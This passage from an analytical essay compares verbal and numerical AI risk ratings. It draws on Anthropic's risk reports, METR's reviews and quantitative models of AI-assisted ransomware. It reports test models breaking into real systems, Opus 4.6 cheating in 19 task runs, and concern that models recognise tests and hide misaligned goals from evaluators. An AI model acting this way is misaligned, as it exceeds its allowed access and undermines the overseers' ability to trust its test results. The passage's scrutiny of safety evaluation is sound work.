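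These incidents are precursors, and Anthropic reported the number of trials, which NASA's managers often lacked. It found the three July cases by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts in which a model could have reached the internet. If each case was a single run, the rate is about 1 in 47,000, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. A prediction of 1 in a million per run would have been badly wrong. Anthropic had published no such prediction, so the incidents could make Anthropic less certain without showing how far off its earlier estimate had been.

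The scan also missed a fourth incident. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to ask whether Anthropic could "affirm that these three incidents are the only ones". Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

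The fourth incident happened before the February ratings. Anthropic based its case for Opus 4.6 partly on the lack of warning signs in its tests and in its experience with earlier models, but an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into a real system without anyone at the company noticing. The model may simply have been trying to complete its hacking exercise, so the incident doesn't show that it had dangerous goals. Still, this warning sign went unseen for about seven months, which makes the absence of others less reassuring.

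Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the August report before considering any fourth case. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would reveal a model behaving badly, but it had found the first three incidents only through a retrospective search prompted by OpenAI's troubles. Mowshowitz also rejected the company's claim that its eight routes to catastrophe were sufficient for the analysis. He argued that analysts who list eight dangers and explain how they have dealt with each have shown little about a danger they did not list.

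### Level and confidence in a single word

Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it was raising the rating because it had become less certain. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating, even though the risk could be lower than expected as well as higher, because an estimate close to zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

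Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the company's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. With 99 percent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,000. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 95 percent, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 2,000. It has more than quadrupled, even though the risk if the argument is sound hasn't changed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Mowshowitz reasoned similarly, writing that he would rate the risk as "low" even if he accepted the claims, because the whole model might be mistaken.

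Later readers may need to know why the rating changed, and a single word doesn't show this. If the rating goes back to "very low" next year, the models may have become safer, or Anthropic may have become more confident in the same conclusion. Readers would need evidence about the models to check the first explanation, and evidence about the argument, such as a thorough search that found no more incidents, to check the second. Anthropic repeated its explanation in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but a reader who sees only "low" misses it.

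Anthropic had already used a better wording in its February table, which rated the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it could have called the misalignment risk "very low, but with substantial uncertainty". This would have separated the level of risk from the confidence in that rating, as Directive 203 requires of intelligence analysts. The company may have worried that people would read this as no change at all. Journalists would probably have left the uncertainty out of their headlines, whereas the change from "very low" to "low" made the news. A numerical range would have conveyed both the level and the confidence. For example, a change from "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000" to "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000" would show that only the upper end had risen.

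Mowshowitz also disputed that the arguments supported "very low". In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone has deliberately caused, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk must be at least "low" if the word has the same meaning in both places. The best defence of Anthropic is that the meanings differ, since in February the company had also used "low" loosely to describe risks that it rated "very low". That would remove the contradiction, but readers would still have to work out from context which meaning of "low" applies.

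He himself judged the risk "definitely at least" low and was inclined to call it medium, though he still thought a catastrophe in the near term unlikely. Anthropic's arguments were weaker than he had expected, so reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. But he praised the company for revealing much that it could have kept private, including several embarrassing mistakes.

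### The weapons rating that Anthropic revised

One of the disclosures led Anthropic to correct an earlier rating. The company uses classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous requests, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026. The conversations carried a label for internal use, which exempted them. Mowshowitz puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

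The gap in the filters was open when Anthropic published its February report, which listed real-time filters among the protections on its most capable models and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to Mowshowitz, the August report reclassifies a February risk from "very low" to "low". He mentions this while discussing misalignment, but the passage he cites is in the part of the report on weapons. The February rating for novel weapons was already "low", so the change must be to the rating for known weapons. The gap in the filters probably explains it.

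A release record should make this kind of later check possible. Anthropic had named the safeguard in its February report, so when it found that the safeguard had been missing from some traffic, it could identify the rating that had relied on the safeguard. If the report had contained only the rating, nobody outside the company could have connected it to the filters. NASA's rule that managers must periodically review the assumptions behind an accepted risk serves the same purpose as this kind of check.

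The correction from "very low" to "low" is harder to evaluate. The contractors were doing paid work for Anthropic's suppliers, and very few of them can have wanted a biological weapon, so the gap may have added almost nothing to the risk. Anthropic's main concern was that one mistake of this size made other undiscovered gaps more likely. If Anthropic had given a number, readers could at least have estimated the gap's direct effect. At a 1 in a billion chance of serious misuse per unfiltered exchange, for example, 133 million exchanges would have added about 0.13 expected cases, and at 1 in a trillion, about 0.0001. The first figure would justify a much larger correction than the second, but the change in wording fits either.

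## How outside reviewers disagreed with a word

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between August 2025 and April 2026. Each time it accepted the rating but criticised the case for it.

A reviewer can disagree with a rating's level, the argument for it, or the confidence placed in it. A reviewer who disagrees about the level thinks the risk is higher or lower than the word implies. One who disagrees about the argument thinks the evidence doesn't establish the rating, even if the rating happens to be right. One who disagrees about confidence accepts the level as the best estimate but is less sure of it. For example, two assessors may both put a risk at 1 in 10,000, but only one of them would be very surprised to learn that it was really 1 in 100.

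### Two reviews of the pilot report

For the 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic showed METR much more than it showed the public, including the unredacted draft, a draft of an internal review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher capability threshold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

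In its first answer to the checklist, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues say that work with the reviewers also supported changes to how the company trains its models.

METR objected mainly to the same reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide a complex plan, partly because it would have to work the plan out in writing. METR replied that a model might learn to conceal a bad motive by something like instinct, and might recognise a test the same way. It also asked how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotage, since poisoning a future model's training data might be easy if nobody took precautions. METR recorded "mostly agree" for two of Anthropic's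 three central claims.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. It wrote that its main disagreement had "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion, but gave no probability or rating of its own. It agreed that the risk was "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic has since used these words for different ratings, so METR's agreement could be read as endorsing either one.

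An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's revisions, though METR also added some issues. The published version therefore shows less disagreement than there was at the start. For its next review, METR (2026) published both an earlier and a later version and recommended the earlier one, which still contains the objections that Anthropic later resolved.

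Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a second review of the pilot report on behalf of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which was separate from the team that wrote the report. Bowman (2025) said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the stress-testing team had all the same information as the report's writers, checked their facts and analyzed many of the results itself. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Its members could see more of Anthropic than METR could, but they also worked there.

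The two endorsements are less reassuring than two independent assessments would have been. Both teams worked mainly from evidence that Anthropic had gathered, and METR read a draft of the internal review before finishing its own. Nobody asked either team to estimate the risk before seeing the rating Anthropic had chosen.

### "Very low" for a stronger model

METR spent about ten weeks reviewing the pilot report but only about three reviewing the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of the Stress-Testing team's new review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Again, it gave no risk level or number of its own.

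METR was less convinced by one of the main supports for that rating, Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked its own position as "uncertain". It suspected that the model could tell when a scenario was artificial, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative. It also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not searched both models for cheating in the same way.

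METR also complained that Anthropic had never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. The lack of a standard affects whether a later reader can check the rating, because Anthropic could regard 19 cheating runs as minor while a critic regarded them as a refutation.

Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments. A single rating for the whole report would probably not have changed.

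METR also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. The lack of incidents is weak evidence for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights were. If a pessimist expected a 10 percent chance of a major incident in those weeks and an optimist expected almost none, the lack of one would favour the optimist by a factor of only about 1.1. An incident can also go unnoticed, as the break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 did from January until August. The weeks of public use are better evidence about the model's abilities, because customers were trying to get as much work out of it as they could.

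Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was a request for testable statements about the abilities sabotage would require. METR still thought the revised report contained too few predictions that events could prove wrong.

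### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the case for it

METR's criticism was harshest in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. For the review, METR received a confidential supplement with an internal review, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the questions from a staff survey.

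Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research was an early indicator for other fields. Before discussing the survey, METR wrote that it thought this was probably right but wanted evidence that dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity would not come first. It also objected to using full automation as the test, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

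METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but "would likely disagree" based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, before those months of public use, so METR's agreement in May shows that the rating held up, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it when it accepted the risk of release. Mowshowitz drew a similar distinction in *Claude Opus 4.6* when the model came out. He thought Anthropic was right that it could release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its system for deciding this had broken down.

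METR calls an issue "critical" only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the report's conclusion, and it gave no issue that grade in the May review. But METR said that without outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. The same flaw can therefore get a milder grade when outside evidence supports the conclusion.

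Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review under a confidentiality agreement, but it vetoed neither. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so withholding one would have attracted attention. METR wants Anthropic's power over future reviews limited to removing sensitive information.

### Sixteen employees and a three-month forecast

Anthropic's 2025 system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each list a staff survey, called an "internal model use survey", after a series of tests on research tasks such as writing a compiler. By 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of independent work. The survey became the main evidence because those tests could no longer show what Opus 4.6 could not do.

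Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR's two 2026 reviews together report the employees' answers from before and after Anthropic contacted some of them.

| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50 percent) | 11 | 15 |
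| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Five people, almost a third of the group, had disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The company followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

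METR discovered this inaccuracy only because it got more information between its reviews. In March, it wrote that all five had changed their answers. By May, it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would count 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

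Following up was reasonable, since people misread survey questions and a good elicitation lets them revise their answers, but Anthropic contacted only the five whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The wording of the survey may also have influenced people. Anthropic told them at the start that their answers would help it decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher tier in its safety rules, and used a table to ask about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

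The lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 percent, so the 16 answers of "unlikely" could each have meant 1 percent or 40 percent. Yet Anthropic used these answers to conclude that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and then to rate the risk of a catastrophe as very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

Asking each person for a probability would have preserved the differences that Anthropic's categories removed. Suppose the 11 had written 2 percent, the three 60 percent and the two 95 percent. The median would be 2 percent and the mean about 25 percent, so either one alone would mislead. Publishing all 16 figures would show a large group that thought the event very unlikely and a small group that expected it. Anthropic could also have kept each person's first and final figures, as Feynman did when he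 recorded both "cannot quantify" and 1 in 100,000 in his poll at Marshall.

The three-month limit would have made these forecasts checkable. If Opus 4.6 had not become a replacement by May, a forecast of 2 percent would have received a Brier penalty of 0.0004 and a forecast of 45 percent a penalty of about 0.2, although both count as "unlikely". But someone would first have had to seriously try to build the improved tools, since otherwise a "no" might mean only that nobody had tried.

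Percentages would not have fixed every problem. After its earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people can judge such effects well, especially for a model they have barely used. A figure of 2 percent from someone who had used the model for a few days may be no better informed than "unlikely". The sample was also small. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees had thought the model met the threshold, up to about 17 percent of all employees could have thought so, at 95 percent confidence.

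### What agreement on a word leaves open

METR recorded its disagreements with the arguments in detail, along with some of its doubts about how confident to be, but it recorded no disagreement about the risk level.

| Review | Level | Argument | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Agreed | 12 issues, 3 of them significant | "Slightly reduced" by the main disagreement |
| March 2026 | Agreed | "Uncertain" that the model could not hide its goals | Would be lower without weeks of public use |
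| May 2026 | Agreed | Evidence in the report "inadequate" | Depends on evidence from outside the report |

METR's scale of agreement can fail to separate these columns. "Mostly agree" could mean that METR thought a risk was slightly higher than Anthropic did, or that it rated the risk the same but was less sure. Anthropic changed the level only in August, when it raised its misalignment rating after the incidents. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz.

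Defenders of ratings in words can argue that published reasoning exposes more disagreement than a number would. If Anthropic had published only "1 in 50,000", METR could have called it too low or too high, but would have had no survey or claim about hidden goals to question. METR's detailed questions also led Anthropic to find an error in its account of Opus 4's training, which comparing two probabilities could not have revealed.

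Reasons can also help a reader predict when an agreement will break down. In 2025, METR accepted the rating for Opus 4 largely because the model was not very capable, and was less persuaded by Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals. A reader could have predicted that METR would become more doubtful as the models improved. It did, going from "mostly agree" on whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning to "uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. A reader could not have predicted this if METR and Anthropic had both written only "1 in 50,000" in 2025.

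Reviewers can endorse the same word while holding very different odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic and METR agree on a 1 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and on a 5 percent chance that such goals would cause a catastrophe if the tests missed them. If Anthropic thinks the tests would miss them 2 percent of the time, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000. If METR is uncertain and puts that chance at 40 percent, the risk is 1 in 5,000. Both might call the result "very low", and METR could have written the same review. The real estimates may be much closer together, but readers can't tell from the published text.

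*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* welcomes Anthropic's descriptions of how strong each piece of evidence was, but says there was still "a lot of wiggle room to disagree". Two readers who accept that one piece of evidence is "moderate" and another "weak" may combine them differently, and neither can point to a mistake by the other.

METR could have published its own probability next to its objections, as the nuclear safety panel did when it disputed NASA's figure for the shuttle's boosters, but it would have had little to base one on. Bowman said that Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" suggests rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't yet have. Journalists might also have quoted METR's number without the objections. Still, METR had to decide that the risk was "very low" rather than "low", so it must have had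 at least a rough idea of the size of the risk. It came closest to attaching a number to the phrase in its advice on the survey, where it suggested "<1%" as an answer nearer to "very low" than "below 50 percent". That figure was for the chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months, and 1 percent would be an alarming estimate for a catastrophe.

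## Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Cybercrime offers more evidence for a risk estimate than sabotage by AI models does, because criminals attack thousands of organisations every year and some victims report their losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of evidence to estimate how much damage attackers would do with and without help from AI. Its lead authors work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk.

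They object to capability thresholds because a threshold doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced it. They also argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Their report covers nine scenarios, from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing missile designs. For each, they estimate the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

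### A ransomware attack in numbers

In the scenario the researchers worked out most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand money. They began with a baseline in which AI gives criminals no significant help.

The researchers assumed that 10 groups specialise in such attacks. They estimated how many attacks each group makes a year in three ways. The first, based on how much work ten people can do, gave 150. The second, based on past successes, gave 350, and the third, based on how often a gang needs to be paid to stay together, gave 400. They chose 200, giving most weight to the first method. A reader who prefers the third can use 400 instead, which doubles the final answer.

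To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what hackers do. They assumed that every step has to succeed and estimated the chance of each given that the previous one had worked. They gave the attackers a 65 percent chance of spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network, 90 percent of collecting valuable data, 90 percent of staying in contact with their malicious software and 80 percent of doing serious damage by encrypting files. These four multiply to 42 percent. The other steps, which include getting in and gaining administrator rights, lower the overall chance to 6.4 percent.

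The damage consists of the ransom and the cost of recovery. The researchers put the average ransom at $550,000 and assumed that 30 percent of victims pay, which gives $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery adds $650,000. The baseline is then:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million per year

Some of these inputs are disputed. The 30 percent comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, but a survey by the security firm Sophos found that 56 percent of victims had paid and got their data back. Using 56 percent would raise the damage per attack by only about 18 percent, because recovery accounts for most of the cost. The choice between 200 and 400 attacks affects the estimate far more. Readers can compare these effects only because the steps are published.

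The researchers also compared the result with an outside figure. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison relies on the researchers' own estimate of the number of such criminals, and it tests only the baseline, not their estimate of what AI adds.

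### From test scores to probabilities

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues needed to link a model's test results to each number in the calculation. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this with one test and one number. For the full calculation, Murray and colleagues used two tests, Cybench, which is a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate each number again, imagining that criminals had an AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one.

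Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to convert their scores. The best system they knew of on BountyBench had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would make 120, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The experts were estimating the effect of an imaginary model with roughly the same overall ability.

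The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each number and each task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts first answered separately, then met online to discuss their differences, and then answered again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round.

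That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios. Instead, the researchers gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five security professionals and had it answer as each of them. They also did this for the ransomware scenario, to compare the simulated experts with the human ones.

To combine the answers, the researchers first fitted curves to each expert's estimates, showing how likely that expert considered each value. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked an expert at random, drew one value for each number from that expert's curves, multiplied the values and repeated the process 100,000 times. Drawing all the values from the same expert matters because someone who expects more attackers may also expect more successful attacks, and mixing different people's answers would hide that person's high total.

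### The results and the disagreements

The table gives the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario. Each cell has the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. The last column is for a hypothetical AI that can solve the hardest tasks.

| | Baseline | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
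| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4 percent | 1.6 percent (0.4 to 15) | 4.4 percent (1.3 to 18) |
| Damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the baseline multiplies best guesses together, while the other columns give the peak of a very lopsided distribution. This difference makes it look as if AI made attacks less likely to succeed and left the damage unchanged. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values for every step, as the researchers did for the baseline, gives a success rate of about 11 percent and damage of about $260 million a year. On that comparison, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage about two and a half times. A reader who took only the headline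 figures from the table would miss this increase, which is a fair argument against publishing numbers without the method.

For the AI of 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them for criticism. Some of the results look wrong to them. In two of the nine scenarios, attackers did less damage with the AI of 2025 than without it. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average for no good reason.

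The human experts expected much larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times larger. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The table therefore understates the disagreement. Five personas from one AI model are also less varied than nine people.

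Murray and colleagues published the reasons the experts differed. Some thought AI would bring new criminals into ransomware because it removes the need for skill. Others answered that skill isn't the main barrier, because a newcomer has to be accepted by an established gang, one of which asked for a one-bitcoin deposit, and victims pay only if they have heard of the people threatening them. The experts also disagreed on whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. An investigator could look into either question, for example by checking whether the number of new gangs has risen, but could not have identified these questions from two assessors' ratings of "medium" and "high".

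Some experts judged their own uncertainty better than others. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The researchers measured how closely each person followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and got results from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Such mistakes are easy to find in a list of numbers. Assessors probably also make them when choosing between words, but readers can't detect them from the words chosen.

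### Adapting PRA and setting limits

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes applying the full method to AI systems. Assessors would search systematically for ways a system could cause harm, instead of starting from the dangers people mention most often. They would then estimate bands of likelihood and severity, write down their assumptions and collect the results in a report card. The systematic search addresses the complaint that Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe gives little information about routes not on the list, but it can't guarantee that assessors will find them. NASA's analysts studied much simpler machines and still missed the interactions that destroyed two shuttles.

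*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which came out of a workshop, explains why PRA fits AI poorly without changes. Traditional PRA assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance. Language models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and they can fail in ways that conceal the error. Anyone who takes a joint apart can see a cracked seal, but a wrong answer from a language model can look exactly like a right one. Nobody has worked out a correction for AI like the factor of five for the early shuttle.

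A second group of proposals concerns limits on risk. NASA can compare an estimate with a maximum loss-of-crew probability, but AI developers mostly base their decisions on a model's capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that this uses capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. It also warns about relying on marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline, because developers choose different baselines and can change them. If each new model adds 5 percent to the risk from the models before it, every release looks harmless, but the total risk doubles after 15 releases.

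*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits based on expected harm for misuse and uses a different approach for automated AI research. The misuse limits are meant to let outsiders compare companies and eventually enforce a common standard. As in the ransomware calculation, assessors would separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway, and link the added harm to test scores. The paper also finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit. A month later, Anthropic published a very wide range for that danger, which somewhat supports the finding.

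A limit on expected harm would also have to specify which number in an estimate it applies to. Suppose a regulator allowed $150 million of added damage a year and an assessor estimated a range like the one in the table. The most likely value would be within the limit, but the 95th percentile would be more than ten times the limit. Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster has the same expected cost as $100 million of ordinary ransomware damage every year. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, which would distinguish these two dangers.

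*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends setting such limits with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which probabilities depend on which others. Murray and colleagues built their scenarios as Bayesian networks. The main advantage of these networks for a written record is that a later reader can change one probability and see how the rest change.

### Where there is data and where there isn't

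Repeated misuse has the best data because ransomware, fraud and stolen passwords produce victims, payments and police reports every year. The record is still lopsided because attackers rarely publish their failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations.

Developers also have usable data on unauthorised actions by their own models, because they can record every run. OpenAI's decoy tests and the break-ins among Anthropic's test transcripts each give a rate for particular models in particular tests. An engineer can use these rates to estimate how many similar incidents will occur in the next 100,000 similar runs. To estimate the risk of serious harm, the engineer also needs the probability that an incident leads to it.

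Nobody has data on a first catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. Researchers can list the steps that might lead to one, as they did for ransomware, but almost every number they assigned to those steps would be an opinion. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 notes a lack of evidence even on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging AI risks.

*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) describes a survey in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the experts need not believe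 the chance is anywhere near that high. The survey covered the risks one at a time, so few of the experts can have combined their answers.

The format of the survey may also have affected the figures. According to MIT FutureTech, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic, and the site displays the average for each level. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance would have to enter a hundredth of a point, and would more likely enter 0 or 1. An average of 10 could mean that every expert gave 10 points, or that a fifth of them gave 50 and the rest gave none, and readers could tell which from the individual answers.

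### Objections that are specific to AI

The most obvious objection to these estimates is the lack of past cases. Murray and colleagues answer that splitting a danger into steps lets assessors use data where it exists and guess only at the rest. They add that experiments on what AI can do for attackers measure only today's systems, while expert estimates tied to test scores can cover abilities that no model has yet. This is a good answer for ransomware, where AI changes the numbers in a familiar crime, but the researchers concede that it fails for entirely new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. Nearly every step in a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model also lacks a precedent.

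Critics also point out that models change with each release, so an estimate may be out of date within months. The modellers address this by tying their estimates to levels of ability rather than to particular products, so an assessor can test a new model, find its level and read off the risk without asking the experts again. The method stops working when a model solves the hardest task, because it then can't distinguish that model from a much stronger one. This may already have happened, given how far models have advanced in hacking since October 2025. Estimates can also go out of date because criminals change their methods. Cl0p, a large gang, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal data, but now often only steals data. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in defences.

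A third worry is that models may behave differently when tested. If a model performs worse in a test than it can in real use, an assessor will place it at too low a level. The researchers' network allows for this in principle, because an assessor can enter a range of possible levels instead of one, but someone would still have to decide how wide the range should be. The problem is less serious for misuse, since criminals would also have to draw out the hidden ability. It is much worse for misalignment, where the danger is that a model behaves well under observation and badly elsewhere. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests could then mean that the model is safe or that it recognises tests, and more test runs won't show which.

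The objection I'd expect statisticians to press hardest is that the experts may all be wrong in the same way.

Averaging experts' estimates helps only if their errors differ. With nine experts whose errors are independent, the error of the average is typically a third of one expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone reads the same reports, the error of the average is only about 25 percent smaller than one expert's, and adding a thousand more experts would barely reduce it.

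Murray and colleagues collected the experts' first estimates separately and asked for reasons, which limits the influence of confident speakers, but they acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth. Every expert also saw the same baseline and may have stayed too close to it. The five simulated experts are more prone to shared error because they all came from the same AI model. Ratings in words have the same weakness, since people at a company who all underestimate a danger will agree on "very low" as readily as on 1 in 100,000. A number can at least be shown to be wrong by later events, provided that it concerns something that happens often enough.

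### Forecasts that events can score

A developer could make its estimates checkable by forecasting precursors, such as the number of serious incidents in the next six months. Suppose a pessimist expects an average of 4 such incidents in that time and an optimist expects 0.5, and that incidents happen independently at a steady rate. Exactly three incidents would have a probability of 20 percent under the pessimist's forecast and 1.3 percent under the optimist's, so that outcome would favour the pessimist by a factor of about 15. If the pessimist also put the chance of a catastrophe in those six months at 1 in 1,000 and the optimist put it at 1 in 10,000, six months without one would favour the optimist by a factor of only 1.0009.

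Under the logarithmic rule, the optimist's penalty would be 4.4 and the pessimist's 1.6. We can therefore learn more from one six-month forecast than from decades without a catastrophe. A developer could also get several scores from each period by forecasting each kind of incident separately, such as models reaching an outside company's systems or monitors missing a harmful action.

Such a forecast needs a definition of "serious", an expected number of runs and someone other than the forecaster to count the incidents. Without the number of runs, a company could beat its forecast by testing less. If it did its own counting, it could also find fewer incidents by searching less carefully. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a fourth break-in, so a forecast of three incidents would have looked correct until staff found the fourth.

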